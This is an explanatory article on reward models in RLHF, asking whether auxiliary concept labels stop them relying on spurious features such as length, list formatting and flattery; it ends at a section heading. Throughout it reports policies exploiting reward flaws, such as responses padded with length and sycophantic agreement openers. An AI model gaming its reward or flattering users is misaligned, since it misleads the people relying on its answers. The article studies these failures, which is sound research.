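# Can auxiliary concept supervision stop reward models from relying on spurious features?

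## What is a spurious feature in a reward model, and how could extra labels help?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use that number to train language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. Annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although the feedback now often comes from another AI model.

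A comparison records which response won, but not why. If the better answers in the data also tend to be longer or to agree with the user, a reward model can predict many of the choices from length and agreement alone. One proposed fix is to have annotators also label specific properties of each response, such as whether it is correct or flattering. Training then uses these concept labels to make the reward depend on the qualities it should measure.

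### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the modern version. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score that the network gives to a response. The probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ is then

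$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Each training example consists of a prompt, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected response $y_r$, and the loss on it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

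The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, 0.69 when the two responses tie, and 2.13 when the chosen response trails by two points. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the network can reduce it by using any property that separates chosen from rejected responses, regardless of what the annotators were judging.

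Developers usually build the network by taking an existing language model and replacing its next-word predictor with a small linear layer, the reward head. In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) writes the reward as $r = w^\top h + b$. Here $h$ is the network's final internal representation of the prompt and response (4,096 numbers in one of the models Nadaf studied), $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant.

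### What the score is for

The model that developers train against the reward, or whose outputs they select with it, goes by the name of the policy. The simplest method of selection is best-of-n: sample $n$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. This leaves the policy's own weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes them, usually by pursuing the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

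The first term is the average reward of the policy $\pi$'s responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' distributions over responses differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

The optimal policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Because the reward is in the exponent, a small error in the score can come to dominate the policy's behaviour. Suppose padding an answer with empty sentences adds one point of reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the padded version relative to the plain one is 7.4 times what it was under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000.

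To measure such damage, researchers need to compare the score being optimised, the proxy reward, with a more trusted measure of quality, the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

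More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising that number to about its fourth power.

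### Intended and spurious features

An intended feature is a property of the response that the reward should measure, such as correctness. A spurious feature predicts preference in the training data, but the reward should not measure it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a spurious feature more strictly, as one that does not affect the expected true reward when the prompt and every other feature are held fixed. Whether a feature is spurious in this sense depends on the dataset, and they acknowledge that length may not meet this definition, since longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more content.

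*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the common spurious features with a question about the health benefits of exercise. A response can stretch a one-sentence answer into a paragraph without adding useful content (length), turn it into a numbered list (formatting), or open by congratulating the user on an insightful question (flattery, or sycophancy in the wider sense of deferring to the user).

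A spurious feature can get into a reward model's score when it predicts which answer annotators choose. Suppose a training set has 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and annotators always choose the correct one. If the correct answer is also the longer one in 80 pairs, a rule that picks the longer answer is 80% accurate. On data where the correct answer is longer in only 20 of 100 pairs, the same rule is 20% accurate, far worse than random guessing. A rule that picks the correct answer is 100% accurate on both datasets.

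The loss does favour the second rule, because of the 20 pairs in which the short answer is right. These pairs provide a little overlap, which *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) discusses as the presence of every combination of features in the data. But a network can only use the second rule if it recognises correctness without error. Suppose instead that its internal cue for correctness is right 75% of the time, independently of length. The weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss are then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for length and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for correctness. Because length has the larger weight, it determines the choice whenever the two cues disagree. The network therefore makes the same choices as the length rule, with 80% accuracy on the training data and 20% on the reversed data, even though it has learned something real about correctness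 and gives it substantial weight. Adding ten thousand more pairs with the same 80:20 split would not change the weights.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case with real models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They put the sentence "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and in front of the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained an ordinary reward model on the pairs and used it to train a policy. For 92.67% of test prompts, all 50 sampled responses contained the sentence. The reward model was not the only cause, because the policy had first learned to imitate the chosen answers and already tended to open that way.

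Such cues occur naturally in preference data. In 2,500 examples from a widely used preference dataset, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two responses had list-style structure, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. Recent reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings. For each model, they kept only the questions it scored correctly when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then gave the wrong answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases.

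In their results on length, an older model showed the usual bias towards long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, penalised length so much that a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. A reward model can therefore still depend on a spurious feature after the direction of the bias has reversed.

### Encoding, using, exploiting

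Claims that a reward model "has learned" length or correctness conflate three questions, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the next.

Researchers usually test whether a network *encodes* a feature with a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the feature from the internal representation $h$. A successful probe shows that $h$ contains the information, but not that the score depends on it. The representation has thousands of dimensions, the reward head uses only the single direction $w$, and a feature can be encoded in a direction orthogonal to $w$. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated the general point by training language networks on data in which some linguistic feature was useless for the task. Probes recovered the feature from these networks about as well as from networks whose task required it.

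Testing whether a reward model's score depends on a feature requires changing that feature, keeping the rest of the answer as constant as possible, and measuring how the score changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to undo the change. Both answers in each pair had therefore been rewritten, and they differed mainly in the feature being tested. Across five features, the preferences of the models they tested conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For list formatting, reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases because people liked the lists too, so a surface feature is not necessarily spurious.

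Attempts to identify what a model relies on without intervening on it have a poor record. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the 100 internal features that a truthfulness probe weighted most with the 100 to which the language model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily. Nadaf similarly found that, in two reward models, a component's total contribution along $w$ did not predict what happened to the score when that component's activity changed (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03).

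Whether a policy exploits a spurious feature depends on the policy and the optimiser as well as on the reward model. A slight preference for length may do no harm on test pairs of similar length, but a great deal once a policy can write responses four times as long. A policy may also leave a flaw in the score unexploited. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), the proxy rewards barely distinguished responses that accepted a user's wrong suggestion from responses that did not, although the gold reward was clearly lower for the former. A policy could have become more sycophantic without losing proxy reward, but none measurably did. Response length did grow, in one case from 218 to 847 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). Removing one spurious feature from the score does not guarantee that exploitation will stop, since the policy may shift towards another, which Lamparth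 and colleagues call bias substitution.

Concept labels most directly affect the answers to the first two questions. A method can make a network encode correctness and still leave the reward dependent on length.

### Three ways to use concept labels

An auxiliary head is an extra output layer on the shared network. It learns to predict a concept label while the reward head learns to predict the preference. This is meant to make the shared representation encode the intended feature clearly enough that the reward head uses that feature instead of a cruder cue.

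Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict a chosen feature, such as length, from the representation $h$, and trains the network that produces $h$ to make that prediction fail. If $h$ contains no information about the feature, a reward computed from $h$ cannot depend on it.

A concept bottleneck computes the reward only from predicted concept scores, for instance 0.7 times correctness plus 0.3 times clarity. A property that is not among these concepts should then not affect the reward, and anyone can read each concept's weight.

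Labels can mark features that should affect the reward, such as correctness and following instructions, or features that should not, such as length and flattery. Some features take much less effort to label than others, since a program can count words but someone has to judge whether a proof is right. How the reward should use a named feature is a separate question. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from scores on named criteria, with weights fitted to an AI model's preferences. The weight on sycophancy came out positive, even though the written principles guiding those preferences explicitly discourage it. Because sycophancy was a named criterion, the researchers could see its weight and replace it with a penalty. The resulting language models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

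## Which labels are needed to tell intended features from spurious ones?

In the 80:20 example, only the 20 pairs in which the shorter answer is correct can show which rule the annotators followed. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened under a different treatment, gives conditions under which such data determine the reward. Concept labels help with only some of those conditions.

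### When preferences determine the reward

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison as an experiment in which the prompt $x$ and the responses $y$ and $y'$ together form the treatment, and the annotator's choice $L$ is the outcome. Every annotator has a potential outcome $L(x;y,y')$ for every possible combination of texts, but the data contain outcomes only for the few combinations the annotator read. Drug trials have the same difficulty, since nobody can observe how a treated patient would have done without the drug. A reward model has to predict the unobserved choices because the policy will write responses that no annotator has seen.

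Three assumptions connect the potential outcomes to the data. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the annotator's potential outcome for the texts shown. *Unconfoundedness* means that the potential outcomes are independent of which texts the annotator received. *Positivity* means that every combination of texts has some chance of appearing. Under these assumptions, the average potential outcome for a set of texts equals the average choice recorded for them, and the Bradley-Terry model converts that average into a difference between two rewards.

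Unconfoundedness fails easily when annotators write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask technical questions, receive answers full of jargon and may well prefer them that way, so a reward model trained on their choices can favour jargon for everyone. Labelling the responses does not fix this, because the missing information is about the annotators. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested adversarial removal in a simulation and found that it stopped helping once annotators' objectives and prompt types were perfectly correlated.

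Positivity over texts cannot be achieved because any dataset omits almost all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with a list of features. *Latent sufficiency* requires that the listed features together determine the reward. *Latent positivity*, which is overlap applied to these features, requires that every combination of their values can occur. If both hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the choices recorded for one pair of responses carry over to any new pair with the same features. The list should also include features of the prompt, because the same feature can deserve a different reward under different prompts. For example, the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a story.

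A short calculation shows why overlap matters. Let the true reward be $a z_1 + b z_2$, where $z_1$ is correctness and $z_2$ is length, and suppose that the two responses in every pair differ by the same amount $\delta$ on both features. The difference in reward is then

$$a\delta + b\delta = (a+b)\,\delta$$

Preferences can reveal the sum $a+b$ but not $a$ and $b$ separately. A reward that depends only on correctness and one that depends only on length fit the data equally well, however many pairs there are. Labeling both features would not separate them, because the two sets of labels would contain the same differences. But the labels would show the developer which combinations of correctness and length are missing and need to be collected.

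### What happens when overlap is scarce

In practice two features rarely coincide completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the more realistic case, in which informative pairs exist but are few, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several named aspects. They took two of the aspects, truthfulness ($z_1$) and instruction following ($z_2$), and defined the true reward as

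$$r = \tfrac{1}{4} z_1 + \tfrac{3}{4} z_2$$

This formula determined which response in each pair won. The reward models received only the texts and the winners, not the two scores. Each was a small network trained on fixed internal representations from Llama-3-8B, an open language model.

The training sets had 15,000 pairs each and differed in the correlation between two quantities, the difference in truthfulness between a pair's responses and the difference in how well they followed instructions. One test set had the same correlation as the training set. The out-of-distribution test set contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

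| Correlation in training | Share of pairs in which the features disagree | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column approximates the actual datasets, using a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed features, $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. It explains the pattern in the other two columns. When both features favour the same response, any positive weights give the right answer, so the pair provides no information about the weights' relative size. At a correlation of 0.9, the features agree in about six pairs in seven, both in training and in the ordinary test. Accuracy on that test therefore barely changes, and a developer who used no other test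 would see almost no sign of a problem.

The correlation accounts for only part of the gap between the two tests. Even with uncorrelated training data, the out-of-distribution score is 4.8 points lower. Some difference is expected because the two features partly cancel in the out-of-distribution pairs, leaving a smaller difference in reward. A better measure of the correlation's effect is the fall within the last column, which is 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 on the ordinary test.

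Truthfulness and instruction following have a correlation of 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so an unmodified sample is close to the third row. Both features are intended here. A reward model can give two good qualities the wrong relative weights for the same reason that it rewards length instead of correctness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard the decline as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve, since every combination of the features occurs. That is true if the network can detect both features accurately from the text. But if it can detect one of them only through an unreliable cue, the 80:20 example applies, and more data with the same correlation won't correct the weights.

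### Labels for intended features

In the 80:20 example, suppose that training on correctness labels raises the reliability of the network's correctness cue from 75% to 90%. The cue's weight rises from $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ to $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, while the weight on length stays at 1.39. The correctness cue now outweighs the length cue whenever they disagree, so accuracy is 90% on both the original and the reversed data.

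The score still depends on length, so a policy could gain reward by writing more, even though length no longer changes which response in each pair scores higher in these two datasets. Labeling an intended feature can make that feature easier to use, but it does not restrict which other features affect the score.

Another advantage of correctness labels is that they do not require preference pairs. An annotator can judge a single response, so a developer can find and label short correct answers and long wrong ones, even if the preference data contain few of them. If the labelled responses instead have the same 80:20 split as the pairs, the correctness head can reduce its loss by using length, and the original problem recurs in that head.

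Leaving out an intended feature causes a different error, known in statistics as omitted-variable bias. Take the UltraFeedback reward again, with both features on the same scale and a correlation of 0.63, and suppose that the developer has labels for truthfulness only. If the developer predicts the reward from truthfulness alone by least squares, its weight comes out as

$$0.25 + 0.63 \times 0.75 \approx 0.72$$

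instead of 0.25, because truthfulness gets credit for the instruction following that usually accompanies it. On data where the correlation is −0.8, the best weight would be $0.25 - 0.8 \times 0.75 = -0.35$, so the fitted rule would tend to prefer the wrong response. Truthfulness is a perfectly good concept, and its labels could be flawless. The error comes from the missing one. If a reward model is free to use other information, it may instead fill the gap with whatever accompanies the unlabelled quality, and for completeness that is likely to be length. Nobody can list every quality that matters in a good answer, which makes latent sufficiency the hardest of the assumptions to satisfy with labels (choosing which concepts to label next is a research problem of its own).

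### Labels for spurious features

A developer who has labels for a spurious feature can break that feature's association with the preference. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, worked out when this succeeds. They studied classifiers, but the same logic applies to reward models. Each training example has an input $x$, a label $y$ to predict and an auxiliary label $v$ for a known shortcut. The auxiliary label is available only during training. Their method has two parts.

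The first part gives each example the weight

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

Combinations of $y$ and $v$ that are rarer than independence would predict get more weight, and those that are more common get less. In the 80:20 data, suppose the two responses are in random order, $y$ records whether the first one won, and $v$ records whether it was longer. The 80 pairs in which the longer response won get a weight of 0.625 each and the other 20 get 2.5, so both groups have a total weight of 50. Length then no longer predicts which response won, and the reward model's best coefficient on length is zero.

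| Labels used | Weight on length | Weight on correctness cue | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.10 | 80% | 20% |
| Correctness, raising the cue's reliability to 90% | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% |
| Length, for reweighting | 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% |

Reweighting lowers accuracy on the original data by five points, because the shortcut was useful there. It does not improve the recognition of correctness, so the two kinds of label complement each other.

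The second part of the method is a penalty on the network's internal representation. It measures how much the distribution of representations for examples with $v=0$ differs from the distribution for $v=1$, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and pushes that difference towards zero. Writing $\phi(x)$ for the representation and $f$ for the classifier on top of it, training minimises

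$$\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and the MMD uses the same weights. Each part makes up for a weakness of the other. Weighting alone works with unlimited data but gives erratic results on small samples, because a few rare examples carry so much of the weight. The penalty alone forces the representation to be independent of a shortcut that is correlated with the label in the training data, and so removes part of the useful signal as well.

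Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. In the training images, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They scored models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. On test data without the correlation, an ordinary network scored 0.62, reweighting alone 0.69, the unweighted penalty 0.70 and the full method 0.75. The full method reduced dependence on the shortcut, but its score was still 0.10 lower than the 0.85 it reached with the correlation intact. This test did not include data with the correlation reversed.

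The theoretical guarantee is that the error stays the same however the association between shortcut and label changes. It rests on four assumptions:

- The developer knows the shortcut in advance and has a label for it (a yes-or-no label in the basic version).
- Every combination of label and shortcut occurs in the training data.
- The input contains the whole of the intended signal in recoverable form.
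- The association between shortcut and label is purely spurious, so that changing one would not change the other.

Newer work still makes the first assumption. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each text so that the shortcut takes a chosen value, but it also starts from a known shortcut with known values.

The last assumption is the doubtful one for preference data. It holds if correct answers merely happen to be longer, but fails if annotators are more willing to choose an answer because it is long, since length then affects the label itself. The short answers that such annotators chose also had to be good enough to overcome the bias, so they are not representative of good short answers, yet reweighting gives them the most influence.

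### Can the intended features be recovered without naming them?

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate every prompt and response. They divide these variables into a spurious group $Z_S$, which depends on a label $S$ for the spurious feature, and a remainder $Z_C$, which is independent of $S$. If the reward model receives only $Z_C$, it cannot use the spurious feature, and nobody has to name or label the intended features.

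Many different sets of hidden variables might generate the same texts, so $Z_C$ may not be identifiable from data. The first theorem shows that it is identifiable under two main conditions. The text must preserve all the hidden variables, so that the process that generates it is reversible. $S$ must also influence the spurious group enough that the probability of any event involving that group changes between at least two values of $S$. A model that reproduces the joint distribution of texts and labels then recovers $Z_C$ up to a reversible transformation, so it keeps all the information in $Z_C$ and adds none from $Z_S$.

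The theorem's guarantee is limited because $Z_C$, by definition, contains only variables that are independent of the spurious label. If correct answers in the training data tend to be longer, correctness is not independent of length, so the theorem, read literally, does not guarantee that correctness is preserved. Yet people want such a method because intended and spurious features are correlated. Makar and colleagues avoid this problem by reweighting the data before they require independence.

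A second theorem replaces the label $S$ with disagreement among annotators. Each annotator's reward must be a linear function of some subset of the hidden variables, and the annotators must vary enough in what they attend to. The method then recovers the variables that all of them share. These are the intended ones if every annotator responds to every intended feature and no spurious feature influences all the annotators. Ng and colleagues point out that the method could not distinguish a spurious feature that every annotator rewards from an intended one. Length, confident tone and tidy formatting are plausible examples of such spurious features.

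Their experiments cover the case with a label. The method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. Training penalizes dependence between $S$ and the part of the list meant to represent $Z_C$. A small reward model then uses only that part. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true versions of $Z_C$ predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

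In their first text test, Ng and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into answers, much as *Beyond Reward Hacking* did. In their second, they used shoe reviews in which positive ones mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. For both tests, they reported each model's worst accuracy across test sets with different correlations.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
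| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Invariance penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A further experiment on the shoe reviews complicates the explanation for this large improvement. A reward model that used all of the autoencoder's variables, including the spurious ones, already reached 0.55. Most of the gain over the ordinary model's 0.31 therefore seems to come from the new representation, and only 0.05 from discarding the spurious part. Discarding it also reduced a separate measure of dependence on the concepts from 0.42 to 0.15. A third model, which used only the supposedly spurious variables, still scored 0.53. If those variables had held only the shortcut, that model would have been wrong almost every time once the correlation reversed, so they must also contain information about whether the review was positive.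 The separation that the theorem guarantees was incomplete even in a simple setting with a clean label.

### Where concept labels come from

These results assume that labels are available. Most public work on reward models takes its labels from a few datasets, two of which are especially common. One is *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which uses human ratings. Nvidia recruited about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the contractor Scale AI. At least three annotators rated each of 21,362 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity on a scale from 0 to 4. The dataset therefore has labels for intended features and for verbosity, which is often a spurious feature.

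Agreement between annotators varied greatly by attribute. The final Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. Part of this agreement comes from selection. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.47 before the team clarified its instructions, kept the three ratings that agreed best and discarded about half of all annotations. This filtering removes careless ratings but not a bias that most annotators share.

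The correlations with overall helpfulness show how much separate information the attributes contain. The earlier figures come from the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which had about 200 annotators and one rating per response.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
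| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Response length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The low figures for verbosity and length are encouraging, but they are averages over all prompts. If people want more detail on some questions and less on others, these preferences can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

The figure for correctness is harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.94 means that the correctness label accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness. In the older dataset, all four attributes together accounted for 73.0% and correctness alone for 72.7% (the square of the unrounded correlation), so the other three added almost nothing. HelpSteer2 suggests that once nearly all responses are coherent, factual accuracy decides how helpful they are. The wording of the task may also have contributed, because the guidelines describe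 helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and the correctness scale also covers completeness, so a response loses points for missing details as well as errors. A model trained on this label learns a mixture of accuracy and coverage, and coverage usually takes more words. HelpSteer2 also acknowledges that some combinations of attributes are rarer than others, which is the overlap problem again.

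*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 255,864 responses to about 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Sensible precautions included giving GPT-4 a written standard for each aspect, having it explain its scores and showing it four responses to the same prompt together. The responses also came from 17 models, including larger and smaller versions of the same model, so that a similar style would appear at different levels of quality.

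Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people by having three students compare 400 pairs of responses. With ties as a third option, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. The students judged which response was better overall, so the check does not show whether a truthfulness score measures truthfulness. Cui and colleagues also warn that AI annotators can favour certain lengths, positions and styles. The first HelpSteer team cited this kind of uncertainty as a reason to use human annotators instead.

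### When one impression colours every score

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities, and psychologists have studied it in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. If an essay seems good, for example, raters give both its grammar and its argument higher marks than they would if they judged each separately. Language models show a similar effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o to find a small number of underlying factors that could explain its scores on five attributes. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on a single factor, with loadings (correlations between each score and the factor) of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so GPT-4o did not treat it as identical to style.

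High correlations alone do not prove a halo, since a capable model may write answers that are both correct and well styled. The same doubt applies to the 0.63 correlation between truthfulness and instruction following in UltraFeedback. Stronger evidence comes from *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), which reports that AI judges tend to give similar scores across attributes even when one quality is clearly worse than the others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, adds that interference grows with the number of criteria, so labelling more concepts to satisfy latent sufficiency could increase interference.

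In the most careful measurement of halo, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays. It defined halo as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity. Sub-scores given in a single request showed halo, and requesting each one in a separate call halved it. There was no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human raters. Whether annotators are human or AI may therefore matter less than whether they score the criteria together or separately. Judging one criterion at a time is now common advice, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts it as its main procedure.

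A reference answer also seems to help. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), language models showed no length bias when they graded exam answers with a rubric that included the official solution. Without the rubric, they gave higher scores and began to disagree with each other. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official solution. Correctness labels are thus most trustworthy for questions with a known answer. Developers most need a learned reward model for open-ended requests, which have no official solution.

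### The spurious feature under a new name

Suppose that annotators raise their correctness scores a little when an answer is long. The label $c$ is then

$$c = t + b\,s$$

where $t$ is the true correctness, $s$ is the length and $b$ is the strength of the bias. A network that learns to predict $c$ perfectly has learned to add $b$ points for each unit of length. If the reward gives correctness a weight $w$, it equals $wt + wb\,s$, and padding an answer increases it even though the design contains no term for length.

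Adding more concepts does not dilute a bias that all their labels share. Suppose each unit of length adds 0.2 to both labels in the reward described earlier, 0.7 times correctness plus 0.3 times clarity. The reward then rises by $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ per unit of length, as much as either label alone. The weights would not reveal the problem, since the reward appears to depend only on correctness and clarity. In this respect a biased concept label is worse than an ordinary biased preference, because its name gives false reassurance.

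Held-out labels cannot reveal the problem because they contain the same bias, so a model that reproduced the bias more closely would score higher on them. Averaging does not help either. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them more stable but no more accurate, and the same reasoning applies to averaging labels from three human annotators who all like long answers.

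A developer could count words and subtract the part of the correctness score that length predicts. But if longer answers are more often correct, this also subtracts some real correctness, and the developer cannot tell how much from the labels alone. To separate length from correctness, the developer needs other evidence, such as an official answer or pairs of responses with the same content, one of them padded. If the padded version gets a higher correctness score, the label is measuring length.

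## Do extra heads trained on intended qualities change what the reward depends on?

The simplest way to use labels for a quality such as correctness is to leave the reward head unchanged and add auxiliary heads that predict the labels from the same representation.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested this design at length under the name SMORM (single- and multi-objective reward model). Write $h_\theta(x,y)$ for the shared representation, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $w$ for the reward head and $V$ for the attribute heads. SMORM minimises

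$$-\mathbb{E}_{D_P}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w^\top[h_\theta(x,y_c)-h_\theta(x,y_r)]\big)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_A}\big\|V^\top h_\theta(x,y)-c\big\|^2$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs $D_P$. The second is the squared error in predicting the attribute scores $c$ on labelled responses $D_A$, which need not overlap with the pairs. After training, a developer can score responses with the reward head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of both. Below, "SMORM" means the reward head alone unless stated otherwise.

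Newer reward models keep the same basic arrangement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains one model on both kinds of data and ignores any attribute that a dataset lacks. In robotics, *Robometer* (2026) trains heads for task progress and success alongside a preference head.

### What the extra loss leaves free

Suppose the representation has only two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second, $h_2$, is the answer's length in hundreds of words. The attribute head for correctness has weights $(1, 0)$, so it reproduces every label and its loss is zero. The reward head has weights $(1, 0.4)$.

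A correct answer of 100 words then gets a reward of $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$. A wrong answer of 400 words gets a higher reward, $0 + 1.6 = 1.6$, even though the attribute head correctly scored it 0.

The attribute loss does not reduce the reward head's reliance on length, because the head's weights $w$ do not appear in that loss. Changing the weight on length from 0.4 to zero, or to 4, leaves the attribute loss at zero. For any fixed representation, the joint loss separates into two independent problems, and the preference data alone determine the reward head. If length predicts the annotators' choices, the best weight on length is the same as it would be without the correctness labels.

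An attribute head can therefore affect the reward only by changing the representation. One way is to make the network's cue for correctness more reliable, which was enough in the 80:20 example for correctness to outweigh length.

The attribute loss can also make correctness easier for the reward head to learn. Suppose the head's weights all start at zero and some feature is $d$ higher in the chosen response than in the rejected one. One training step raises that feature's weight in proportion to $d$, which widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to $d^2$. If the attribute loss moves correct and incorrect answers twice as far apart in the representation, the score gap due to correctness initially grows four times as fast. This advantage fades with longer training because the head can adjust its weights to compensate for scale, but reward models usually train for only one or two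 passes over the data.

Extra heads could also change what the reward depends on in two ways that have little to do with what the labels mean. A second task may keep a large network from fitting chance patterns in a small preference dataset. If the shared layer has limited capacity, features useful for both tasks may also displace those useful for only one.

The labels can also make it easier for the reward to depend on a spurious feature. When SMORM is trained on HelpSteer2, one of its attribute heads learns to predict verbosity. This encourages the network to represent verbosity clearly, and the reward head can then use that representation.

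### SMORM's accuracy on test pairs

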